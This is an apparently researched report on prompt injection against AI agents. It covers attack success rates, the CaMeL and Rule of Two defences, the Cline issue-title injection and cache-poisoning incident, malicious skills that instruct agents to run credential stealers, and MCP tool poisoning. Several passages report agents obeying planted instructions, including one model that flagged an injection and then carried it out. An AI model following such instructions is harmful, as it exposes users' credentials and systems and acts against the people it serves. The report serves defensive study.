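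However, 129 scenarios are too few to establish this. Even if they were a random sample of what the agent will meet, zero failures in 129 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. They are not a random sample, because a tester chose them and future attackers will look for whatever the tester missed. In September, OpenAI added a caution to the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The caution concerns a different kind of test, but it applies equally here.

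OpenAI's recent injection figures are higher. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes an update from August 2026. In direct attacks, where the attacker is the user, GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack other models, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. Rates for two related models, Terra and Luna, were slightly lower. The indirect rate matters more to anyone whose agent reads outside material. These rates are shares of attempts that succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, so they don't measure a customer's risk of a breach.

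The success of an attack depends on the kind of agent as well as the model. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed, even without additional safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards.

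That difference persists in newer models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 nearly matched Anthropic's largest models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It trailed them on Gray Swan's separate benchmark, where most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use. This may be because a coding agent handles fairly predictable material, while a screen can show text from anyone, such as in an advertisement or a sidebar.

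Anthropic's 2025 browser figures are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much the software around a model can help protect it. Anthropic used an adaptive attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. The attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against Opus 4.5 without safeguards, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. These are percentages of individual attempts, so the share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded could have been much higher.

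Opus 4.5 therefore has several published failure rates: 0.5% of attempts in the open competition, 1.4% or 8.0% of attacks in Anthropic's browser test, and 4.7% of single "very strong" attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark. Only the attacks, tasks and safeguards differed between these results. Readers can learn little about an agent's safety from a rate published without those details.

### What repeated attempts add up to

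If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the result of one doesn't affect the others, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 63%. If a developer reduces the success rate per attempt to 0.1%, the chance over 100 attempts falls to about 10%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts still has about a 63% chance. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so a tenfold improvement may not deter anyone.

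Repeated prompt injection attempts are not independent of each other. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a success rate of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts were independent, the rate would be about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. For Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and reached 78.6% after about 200. Independent attempts would have passed 78.6% by the eighth.

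This is probably mainly because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If attacks have a 2% chance per attempt in half of all scenarios and can't succeed in the other half, the average is still 1%. But at least one of 100 attempts would succeed in only about 43% of scenarios, because more tries don't help in the impossible half. Each failure is also some evidence that the scenario is one of the hard ones.

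An attacker who sees how the agent responded can improve the next attempt, so the chance of success may rise with each try. An attacker who has found a phrasing that works can also send it to thousands of people, so one success in the laboratory may produce many victims before the vendor notices. But a vendor that sees 50 failed attacks from one account can close that account. The simple formula leaves out all of these effects, and it is best used as a warning against treating 1% as a small number.

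### Whether anyone can solve the problem

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes how the company trains an automated attacker to find weaknesses in its browser before criminals do. In one demonstration, reported in eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, the attacker put an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. OpenAI then trained Atlas against such attacks, but wrote that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that the company would have to keep strengthening its defences.

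David C reached a similar conclusion in a comparison of prompt injection with SQL injection, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in the same month. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, its practical advice concentrates on reducing the damage a successful injection can do, whereas OpenAI's post mostly describes making injections fail more often. A company that sells a browser agent has a reason to prefer OpenAI's approach, because limiting the agent's powers would also limit the product.

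Opus 5's results are the best evidence against this pessimism, and attack success rates have fallen quickly since OpenAI and the NCSC made their statements. But the developers of the 12 defences also had low rates on known tests. Confidence in Opus 5 should grow if outsiders with time, money and knowledge of the system try to break it and fail.

Some researchers want security that doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. They accept that a model may follow a planted instruction, so they restrict what can happen if it does. Dziemian and colleagues also call for such defences, because some of their attacks worked on so many models.

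### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is the most developed of these designs. It splits the work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second extracts information from outside text but can't call any tools.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find the caterer's address in an email and send the caterer the guest list. The first model writes a program that finds the email, has the second model extract the address, and sends the list there. An instruction in the email to forward the user's bank statements has no effect, because the program has no step for that and the first model never reads the email.

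The attacker could still make the second model return the wrong address, so the software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against rules written in advance. A rule might forbid sending a private file to an address found in a stranger's email unless the user confirms it. The labels attach authority to each piece of data instead of to the whole program, as do Norm Hardy's capabilities, which inspired the name.

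In its designers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It has the most trouble when the right steps depend on what the outside text says. For example, if a user asks an agent to do whatever is on a colleague's list, the agent has to take instructions from the list, but the planning model can't read it. Someone also has to write the rules, and if the rules require confirmation too often, users will start agreeing without looking.

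Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of the tests that broke the other 12 defences, because the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios. They warn that these designs suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness. The warning is more credible because five of them helped design CaMeL and had reason to praise it.

CaMeL's guarantee covers the agent's actions, not the accuracy of its answers. If the second model reads a batch of emails together, instructions hidden in one email could cause it to leave another out of the summary. In the contract scenario, an attacker could use this to make the user miss the deadline without any unauthorised tool call.

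### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta published a simpler proposal, the Agents Rule of Two, in October 2025. Under this rule, an agent should be able to do no more than two of three things in one session: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should approve the agent's actions.

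The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but covers more than data theft, because its last property includes making any change as well as sending data out. A product team needs only a list of the agent's tools to apply it, not new software. For example, a research assistant that browses the open web could run without access to the user's files, and an agent that edits a company's records could read only material from inside the company.

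The rule makes some agents less useful. An email assistant that reads strangers' messages, searches the mailbox and sends replies has all three properties, so someone has to approve each reply. For many people, this would remove most of the benefit of having an assistant. An agent could instead start a new session without the outside text before it acts, but it would then lose whatever it had learned from that text.

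The rule also depends on designers correctly identifying which properties an agent has. A designer might have concluded that Copilot couldn't communicate with the outside until EchoLeak did so through an image. An agent with only two of the properties can still be unsafe. If it reads hostile web pages and private files but can't send or change anything, it may still give its owner false advice. The rule is a good way to find dangerous combinations early, but CaMeL protects more precisely because it checks individual actions.

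### Injection in the wild

Researchers have demonstrated indirect injection in many commercial products, but there is much less public evidence of attackers using it to harm ordinary users.

People have also used hidden instructions outside the laboratory. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that it had found them in 17 research papers that authors at 14 institutions had posted online. The instructions, often in white text on a white background or in tiny letters, were for AI tools to give the paper a positive review. The authors evidently expected some reviewers to have a chatbot do the review. The stakes were lower than in a theft of company data, and Nikkei didn't establish that any of the papers got a better review as a result.

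Few victims are known, which may mean that attacks are rare or that some go unnoticed or unreported. Criminals already have methods that work, such as stolen passwords and false invoices, and until recently most agents had little access worth stealing. But an injection can also include an instruction not to mention it, as the EchoLeak email did, so that the victim sees only a normal answer. Companies that find an attack in their logs don't always publish it. The laboratory results show that a determined attacker can often succeed, but they don't measure how many people are trying.

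At least one injection outside the laboratory reached ordinary users. It began with text in a GitHub issue and led to a tampered release of the coding assistant Cline.

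## The GitHub issue that led to a tampered release of Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent that programmers run in a code editor or from the command line. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen credential to publish a tampered version of its command-line program on npm. Installing this version, cline 2.3.0, also installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, without the user's consent. The theft very probably began with the title of a GitHub issue, a public post that anyone can write to report a problem with a project.

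The security researcher Adnan Khan had described the weakness eight days earlier in *Clinejection* (2026). *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gave Cline's own account on 24 February. Khan quotes the company's figure of five million installs, which some summaries report as five million users, although one person may install a program several times.

### From an issue title to the release credentials

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an automated workflow to their GitHub repository to triage new issues, which means doing a first sorting of them. Whenever someone opened an issue, GitHub started a temporary machine on which Anthropic's Claude read the issue, looked through the code and responded.

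The workflow used a ready-made component from Anthropic, which Cline had configured to let anyone start the agent. This was the first permission Cline should have withheld. Strangers write many of the issues, so excluding them would have defeated much of the workflow's purpose, but a maintainer could have approved each issue before the agent ran.

The workflow then pasted the issue's title into the prompt among Cline's own instructions, where a stranger's text should not have been. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou et al., 2026) advises developers to give the agent only the issue's number and let it fetch the text with a restricted command. This separates the stranger's text from the developer's instructions, but the model still reads both, so an injection could still work.

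The agent could also run shell commands and edit files, which were its most dangerous excess permissions. Khan wrote an issue title that looked like an error message and told the agent to install a helper package before continuing. The package's code ran during installation, before the model could inspect it. Khan recommended limiting the agent to reading files and using a few GitHub functions, which is all it needs to sort issues.

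An attacker who got this far still could not change Cline's code, because the workflow could only read the repository and write to issues. The only secret the attacker could access directly was the Claude API key. To get the publishing credentials, the attacker had to reach a different workflow, which was possible because the two workflows shared a cache.

A cache keeps files that a workflow has already downloaded, so the next run starts faster. Workflows on a project's main branch share one cache, and Willison (2026) explains that Cline's triage and nightly release workflows stored their packages in it under the same name. Nobody can overwrite an entry, but GitHub deletes the least recently used ones when the cache grows beyond 10 GB. An attacker could therefore fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the real entry, then save a tampered one under its name. This technique is called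 cache poisoning, and the TanStack worm also involved it. It became easier in November 2025, when GitHub began deleting excess entries immediately instead of once a day. The release workflow should not have had permission to load files that a less trusted workflow could write.

When the nightly release ran, it would load and execute the tampered files with access to credentials for npm and two editor extension stores. Those credentials should have been limited to test versions, but they also worked for production versions. The stores tie a credential to a publisher, npm ties it to a package, and Cline used the same publisher and package names for both versions. Anyone who stole the nightly credentials could send an update to every user.

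Removing either the agent's shell access or the release workflow's cache would have stopped this attack. Neither change would have disrupted Cline's work much, because the agent could sort issues without a shell and the cache saved only a few minutes per build.

### What Khan showed and what the attacker did

Khan tested only the first part of the chain. He got the agent to run his code in every attempt, using his own Claude key in a copy of Cline's repository, though he doesn't say how many attempts he made. He did not poison Cline's cache or take its credentials, but inferred those steps from Cline's configuration and from earlier disclosures in which he had used the same caching technique.

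The model was Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest attack success rate in the 13-model competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported. Khan's request may have worked so reliably because installing a package is routine for a coding agent. The model's low average rate did little to protect the workflow, because strangers could start it whenever they liked.

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, 11 days after Cline introduced it. He used GitHub's private reporting form and emailed Cline's security address. Over the next five weeks he contacted a developer, the chief executive and the security address again, but received only a ticket number. He published the flaw on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. The company later told him that its response time had been unacceptable.

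According to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. But the attacker seems not to have got the idea from Khan's article. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) reports finding, in an archive of public GitHub activity, a malicious issue opened on 28 January, 12 days before the article. The issue's title closely resembled one in a public repository where Khan had tested the attack. The account that opened it was named "glthub-actions", with a lowercase L in place of the first i, to imitate GitHub's own automation. The account closed the issue within about five minutes and changed the title to "user error".

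Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly releases failed in a way that Khan recognised from his own cache-poisoning tool, which is also public. The attacker probably stole the credentials around then. Khan's test repository therefore seems to have helped the attacker more than his article did, and the article finally led Cline to remove the workflow. Cline had nearly four weeks between the first report and the malicious issue to prevent the theft.

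The attacker's identity is still unknown. Bargury thinks it was a bug bounty hunter, someone who finds security flaws for rewards. The same account had just attacked a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug bounty testing, and the tampered release did little harm. Bargury is highly confident that this person also published cline 2.3.0, but a draft of his findings in mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* (2026) leaves open whether somebody else had obtained the stolen tokens. He did much of the investigation with an AI tool, and his report contradicts itself on whether he recovered one of the attacker's deleted files. The archive is good evidence for the issue's date and wording. The link between that issue and the February release is an inference, though a likely one.

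### The token that Cline failed to revoke

A company that replaces a stolen credential must also revoke the old one, or the thief can keep using it. On 9 February, Cline replaced its credentials for the extension stores. But on npm, it deleted the wrong token, so the exposed one still worked. Cline's staff checked npm's management page for the organisation and saw no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one.

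The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working npm and extension-store credentials for Cline, and he forwarded it to the company. Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked every old token and had found no unauthorised releases. There had been no unauthorised releases by then, but the old npm token still worked. Trying the token would have exposed the mistake, and Cline now requires this kind of direct check on credentials.

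At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish cline 2.3.0. The program was identical to the previous version, but the package included a new instruction to install OpenClaw. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 and marked the tampered one as deprecated at 11:30, about eight hours after it appeared. The editor extensions were unaffected.

*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) puts the downloads at about 4,000. This is plausible, since *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads over the 30 days to 17 February, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. The number of people affected was probably lower, because automated build machines also download packages and some people install them more than once. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according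 to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (The Hacker News, 2026).

Security firms disagreed about how much the unwanted installation mattered. Likhith, whose company StepSecurity sells protection against such attacks, describes OpenClaw as a dangerous payload because it has broad access to the computer and runs a background service that survives restarts. He also mentions a serious flaw in versions before 2026.1.29. But Plate found that the tampered release did not install or start the background service, and it fetched the latest version of OpenClaw, which should not have had the flaw. Plate's view that the attack was closer to a prank is more convincing. OpenClaw is riskier once its owner sets it up and adds skills, some of which are malicious. Cline reported no theft of user data, though the same token would have let the attacker publish a program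 that stole passwords.

There were warning signs before anyone at Cline reacted. According to Likhith, earlier releases had a provenance attestation (a signed record of where and how a package was built), but version 2.3.0 did not. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes after publication. A release-age delay, which blocks very new versions, would have kept users from installing it. StepSecurity's default delay is two days, but nine hours would have been enough.

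Cline may no longer have needed the stolen token. Plate infers from the package's records that Cline had already set up trusted publishing, in which the build pipeline gets a short-lived credential for each release, but had not switched off the older, long-lived tokens. Rizwan says Cline now publishes only through trusted publishing. If it had made that change before 17 February, the mistake with the old token would not have mattered.

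### Whether the attack needed an agent

Build pipelines had a similar weakness before they included AI agents. In a script injection, a workflow pastes text that a stranger controls into a shell command, and the shell runs part of the text as code. The glthub-actions account tried this on New Relic's repository shortly before it turned to Cline, using the name of a branch (a separate line of development in a project) and no AI. If Cline had sorted its issues with a script vulnerable to injection, the attacker could have carried out the rest of the attack in the same way, because neither the cache nor the credentials depended on Claude.

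Nobody has reported another way into Cline's pipeline, though, so as far as anyone knows, the attack depended on the agent. The agent also made the flaw harder to fix. A programmer can fix a script injection by passing the issue title to the shell as a plain value, but a model has no equivalent way to keep a stranger's text separate from its instructions. Rizwan calls giving a shell to a model that reads such text "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

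Many other projects have made one or both of these mistakes. Wang and colleagues examined 13,392 workflows with AI components, from 10,792 GitHub repositories, and judged 496 of them (3.7%) exploitable. In 103 of these, a stranger's text reached an agent with tools, as at Cline. In 419, a later script acted on the model's output, and 26 had both problems.

The second problem is often a familiar kind of script injection in which the attacker's text passes through a model first. GitHub's template for summarising issues pasted the model's summary into a shell command, so a quotation mark in the summary could close the quoted text and make the shell run whatever followed. An attacker only had to get the model to write such a summary. GitHub changed the template in late February 2026, but 93 of the workflows that the study flagged still used the old version.

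The team confirmed these cases by reading the workflow files and checking for effective safeguards, not by attacking the projects. Some of the repositories were tiny, but the affected workflows also included one in OpenAI's repository for Codex and an official example from Google. Many of the flaws would let an attacker change labels or comments but not steal a credential. The study also did not cover cache poisoning, so it doesn't show how many projects could lose their publishing credentials as Cline did. Only 21 of the 1,033 AI components the team analysed had a setting for who could start them.

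Khan's trouble in reaching Cline was not unusual either. Wang and colleagues prioritized reporting 187 previously unknown cases, but in 102 of them the project had no private channel for security reports. At the time of writing, they had received 26 responses.

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested how often such attacks work by running real workflows in temporary repositories. It found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub in September 2026 that mentioned the Anthropic component Cline had used. The three Claude models it tested ignored every malicious instruction in the text of issues and pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). However, it ran each attack only five times, and five failed attempts are consistent with a success rate as high as 43%. The three models did not include Opus 4.5, the one in Cline's workflow.

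Attacks through a project's file of standing instructions for coding agents worked much more often. An attacker can add or change this file in a pull request, and the software around the agent then loads it as though the project's owner had written it. These attacks succeeded against seven of the nine models, including two of the three from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted them.

Isbarov and colleagues also measured how the defences affected the agent's usefulness. Without any defences, all nine of their attacks through pull requests succeeded. Keeping GitHub's credential off the machine's disk reduced this to six without making the agent less useful. When they also restricted the agent's tools and removed instruction files from the proposed change, two attacks still worked and the agent completed four of five ordinary tasks. One of the two attacks got the agent to approve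 flawed code, and the other only increased the project's bill. Refusing to run the agent for outside contributors stopped both, but the agent then completed only three of the five tasks, and outsiders could no longer use it.

Screening for suspicious text would also be difficult. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents*, a 2026 survey of GitHub, found that most hidden text addressed to AI consisted of instructions that projects had written for their own agents. A filter that blocked all such text would mostly interfere with legitimate work.

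## Malicious skills and tools in the registries that agents use

Cline replaced its tampered release after about eight hours. In July 2026, a set of malicious skills stayed in the public registry skills.sh for 22 days and appeared on its list of trending skills. Vercel, which hosts web applications, owns the registry, which lists skills kept in public code repositories.

The fullest account is Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*. Zenity sells security for AI agents, and its researchers were looking for malicious skills to show at a conference, so they had a commercial interest in a dramatic find. But they published a dated list of changes to the attacker's files, which others can compare with their own records.

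### Three weeks on skills.sh

On 2 July, the attacker made a full copy of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a GitHub organisation named "getpaperclipai" (the real one is "paperclipai"). The copy included the skills that teach agents to use Paperclip. By 5 July, skills.sh was listing these skills, and one already showed 2,264 installs. The skill files were still identical to the originals.

The attacker first changed the copied version of Paperclip itself, adding code on 6 July that would download and run another program during normal use. On 11 July, the attacker added the same setup guide to seven places among the skills. An agent that needed to install Paperclip would open the guide and find an instruction to download a program from the attacker's server, run it and delete it. The guide also described the attacker's copy as the only supported version, to steer agents away from the genuine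 package.

The main skill files still described ordinary tasks, so a careful user who read only those would have found nothing wrong. People who write skills often split them into several files so that the agent loads each one only when needed, which keeps the prompt short. The attacker used this practice to put the harmful step in a secondary file. Several skills also referred the agent to one another, so it could reach the guide from a skill that did not contain it.

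The downloaded program looked for credentials. On a Mac or Linux computer, it checked 127 locations, 71 in the user's home folder and 56 in the current project. It collected keys for logging in to other machines, credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud accounts, database passwords, tokens for publishing packages, and the settings of AI coding tools. It then sent everything to the attacker in one bundle. The attacker could replace this program at any time without changing the skills.

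By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the family of skills. The number of victims is unknown and probably much smaller. Vercel counts installs, so one person can be counted several times, including when they install several of the skills together. Some installs date from before 11 July, and even after that date, the setup guide did harm only if an agent had a reason to open it. One three-day-old copy had 2,264 installs, which is surprisingly many. The attacker may have inflated the counter with automated installs, though this is a guess. Zenity Labs ran the skills in a test environment and saw the attacker's server deliver the credential-stealing program, so the attack worked, but it does not name anyone who lost credentials.

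The same attacker had much less success on PyPI, the registry for Python packages. Outsiders reported a look-alike package published on 13 July as malicious in less than two hours, and another published on 20 July in less than one. Researchers and automated services have monitored PyPI for years, while skill registries are new. A harmful sentence in a setup guide is also harder to recognise than a program that reads password files.

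Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report. Copies that people had already installed or that other sites had copied remained, and TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* points out that users have to delete those themselves. An old copy of the guide is dangerous as long as the attacker's server responds. If the program has already run, deleting the skill is not enough, and the owner also needs to replace every credential the program could have read.

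According to TechRadar, Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty names that somebody had reserved, apparently for later attacks.

### The earlier attacks on ClawHub

Attackers had used a skill registry in the same way six months earlier. ClawHub is the public registry for OpenClaw, the agent that the tampered Cline release installed. Snyk's *ToxicSkills* (2026) reports that the number of new skills added to ClawHub each day rose from under 50 in mid-January 2026 to over 500 in early February.

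OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills target OpenClaw users* dates the first group of 28 malicious skills to 27–29 January and a second group of 386 to 31 January–2 February. The skills posed as tools for automated cryptocurrency trading. The attacks depended on the skills' text deceiving the user into running a command, which installed a program that stole wallet keys and browser passwords. The setup guide on skills.sh instead gave the command to the agent, so the user might never see it.

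Removing malicious skills one at a time did not work well. On 3 February, ClawHub took down a skill that posed as the registry's official tool, but Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that a variant with almost the same name was still available and had nearly 100 installs.

The security company Koi first counted 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub, or about 12%. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports 824 on 16 February, but the registry had by then grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen below 8%. Another company, Bitdefender, found that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first few weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks. The companies looked at different skills on different days, so neither company's figures are a good estimate for ClawHub today.

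### Why a skill needs no malicious code

A malicious skill can use the access to files and accounts that the agent reading it already has, whereas conventional malware often has to exploit a flaw to get that access. For example, a skill for writing weekly reports could include an instruction to attach the project's settings file, which contains passwords, to a report that goes to the skill's author. The agent is allowed to take each of these actions, and the skill contains no program for antivirus software to inspect.

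An attacker who publishes a malicious skill has an easier task than one who hides an instruction in an email, because the user installs the skill for the agent to follow. Unit 42 concludes that installing such a skill gives the attacker complete control over the agent's identity. This is somewhat too strong, since the model may refuse a suspicious request and the software around it may ask the user for permission.

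Malicious instructions are also hard to tell from honest ones by reading them. For example, skills.sh lists Vercel's own skill for putting a project online. In February, a Snyk audit displayed on skills.sh's *vercel-deploy* page (2026) rated the skill "critical" because its script uploads nearly the whole project to an outside server. The audit describes the behaviour correctly, but a deployment tool is supposed to upload the project. The same script would be stealing the project if it sent the files to a criminal's server. To tell the two apart, a reviewer has to know who owns the server and what the user agreed to, and can't reliably learn either from the skill's text.

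### Tool poisoning

Tool poisoning works similarly. The attacker puts an instruction in the description of a tool on an MCP server. An agent's software fetches these descriptions when it connects to the server, so the model reads the instruction before doing any work for the user and may follow it without ever using the tool.

A poisoned tool can cause harm through its description alone, by asking the model to use a different tool that the user installed and trusts, for example to read a private file and post the contents to a web address. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) mentions a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs in which a tool that offered a fact of the day could extract a user's entire WhatsApp history. A hidden instruction can do more damage when more of the agent's other tools can change things outside the agent rather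 than only read them. The paper cites a study of 177,000 MCP tools which found that the share able to make such changes rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

A user normally approves a tool once, but the server can supply a different description the next time the agent connects. Researchers call this a rug pull. If the server is a package on the user's machine, the user can keep the version they checked. Many publishers run the server on their own computers, so the user has no copy to keep. A reviewer can test how such a server responds but cannot inspect its code, and the publisher can change that code after the review. The publisher could also send harmless descriptions to reviewers and poisoned ones to everyone else. The agent's software could record each description and warn the user when one changes, but this would not reveal a change in what the tool does with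 the data it receives.

Users can learn little about most publishers. Island's *Your AI can be given secret instructions in plain English* reports that, among MCP packages whose number of maintainers is known, 84% list only one. Of the packages whose owner Island could identify, 92% had no link to a GitHub-verified organisation. Most of these publishers are probably hobbyists and small companies, but an attacker with a new account would look the same. In a test described in OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk Insights for Security Leaders*, nine of 11 marketplaces accepted a malicious server without review, and only GitHub's managed registry blocked it.

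### A test of 12 frameworks and 18 models

Developers usually build agents with a framework, ready-made software that connects a model to its tools. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested whether the choice of framework protects an agent from poisoned tools. Shaikh and Montaruli work at Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. They ran the experiments in July for a workshop in November 2026.

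In each run, an agent received a harmless task and connected to two servers. One offered five legitimate tools for handling files and web requests, and the other supplied poisoned text. The researchers planted a secret in a file and set up a third server to act as the attacker's server. They tested 11 frameworks, plus OpenAI's interface without a framework, with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 combinations. After they excluded errors and unsupported combinations, the attack succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 runs, or 22.9%.

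Not every successful attack stole the planted secret. The secret reached the attacker's server in 255 runs, or 2.8% of those scored. In another 487, the agent contacted that server without sending the secret. In the remaining 1,371 successful runs, the agent made a call that the attacker wanted but did not then contact the attacker's server. The 2.8% probably underestimates thefts, because in 1,067 of those last runs the agent called a tool on the malicious server, and the researchers had built that tool to record the call and send nothing on. A real attacker's tool would have received whatever the agent put in the call.

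The choice of model affected the success rate far more than the choice of framework. Attacks succeeded in 0.4% of runs with Claude Fable 5, 1.5% with Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4% with GPT-5.5, 44.0% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 49.7% with Amazon Nova Pro. Newer models were not always safer, as Mistral Large 3 failed about twice as often as Mistral Large 2. Attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 only ten times, but in four of those it identified the text as a prompt injection and then carried out the instruction anyway.

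Attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time in nine of the 12 configurations, and none of the 12 checked the content of a tool's description. Two configurations had lower rates by accident. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it does not load two tools with the same name, which blocked the 14 scenarios in which the malicious server reused a legitimate tool's name. AG2's rate was 4.6% because it rarely completed the calls that the attacker wanted. In smolagents, which presents tools to the model as code, attacks succeeded 34.4% of the time.

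The low rates for the best models are only limited evidence that they are safe. All 45 scenarios came from published techniques and stayed the same for every model, so some models may have learned to resist them in training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A2M*, instead adjusted malicious tools to the model under attack. Their attacks succeeded 74.4% of the time on the model they used for the adjustments, and 24.5% on four others without further changes. Shaikh and Montaruli also did not measure how well each model did its tasks without an attack. A model that is bad at using tools would also fail to carry out the attacker's instructions, which may partly explain the 4.1% for Gemma 3 27B, a small model. Claude Opus 4.8, however, clearly recognised many of the attacks, since it referred to the poisoned description in 223 refusals.

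Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports about such weaknesses with four organisations, which rejected them all. The maintainers of the MCP software kit replied that the program using the tools should review each call. LangChain, the most downloaded of the frameworks, replied that its library is supposed to pass descriptions on unchanged. Microsoft and deepset, the company behind the Haystack framework, both treat MCP servers as already trusted by the user. Each answer is defensible for a single piece of software, but users have little basis for trusting a server if the marketplace did not review it and the publisher can change it later.

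### What the large scans counted

Security companies have also scanned skills and tools in bulk. ESET (2026), an antivirus maker, covered the most skills. Ox Security scanned MCP servers and ordinary packages as well as skills, and Infosecurity Magazine reports its results. Two smaller projects, NorthEcho and SpiderRating (*State of MCP Security 2026*, 2026), report how many items their scanners flagged and how many they later confirmed. Neither is a strong source, but few of the others publish both numbers.

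| Scan | Sample | Dates | What the labels mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESET | Nearly 900,000 skills from popular repositories | March–May 2026 | "Suspicious" skills need deeper analysis; ESET blocks "malicious" ones | Over 25,000 suspicious, over 3,000 malicious |
| Ox Security, in Infosecurity Magazine | 542,207 npm and PyPI packages, MCP servers and skills | July–October 2026 | "Flagged", with no definition or total | Shares of flagged items only |
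| SpiderRating | 5,725 MCP servers and 10,198 ClawHub skills | 2026 | Flagged at first, then confirmed | 552 flagged, 42 confirmed malicious |
| NorthEcho | 1,139 MCP servers | Not given | Flagged for tool poisoning, then checked by hand | 7 flagged, none confirmed |

Between March and May, the number of skills that ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000. The number it had scanned rose faster, from 60,000 to almost 900,000, so the malicious share fell from about 1% to about 0.3%. The suspicious share fell from roughly 17% to 3%. Many more malicious skills may have been available by May, or ESET may only have found more of them.

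ESET's "suspicious" label covers a lot of normal behaviour. Of the skills it evaluated more closely, 84% run commands, 31% download other tools and 6% load credentials to log in somewhere. ESET acknowledges that legitimate skills do these things too, and considers these behaviours more worrying in certain combinations.

The "malicious" label is also broad. It includes skills for breaking into computer networks, which authorised testers use as well as criminals. These threaten other people's systems more than the person who installs them. Another skill that ESET blocked uses the user's Google Gemini key to evaluate videos, and ESET objects that the skill's developers could later change it to steal the key. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) presents ESET's figures, but ESET counted skills rather than agents, and not all of them were designed to harm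 the people who download them.

Ox Security found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it flagged and 26% of the skills it flagged. It also found instructions to send data out in 44% of the flagged skills. These are percentages of flagged items, not of all servers or skills, and Infosecurity Magazine does not report how many were flagged. The percentages are still useful for comparing kinds of attack. None of the flagged skills ran code on installation, while 16% of the flagged MCP servers ran code on installation or when a program loaded them. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would therefore miss many of these attacks.

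Ox also reports that 67% of MCP servers ran on infrastructure their publishers controlled, and that 82% of malicious components were already malicious in the first version it observed. If the 82% figure is right, the attacker on skills.sh, who started with clean copies, used the less common method. But that figure depends on when Ox first scanned each component. The Paperclip skills were still clean on 6 July, but a company that first scanned them a week later would have counted them as malicious from the start.

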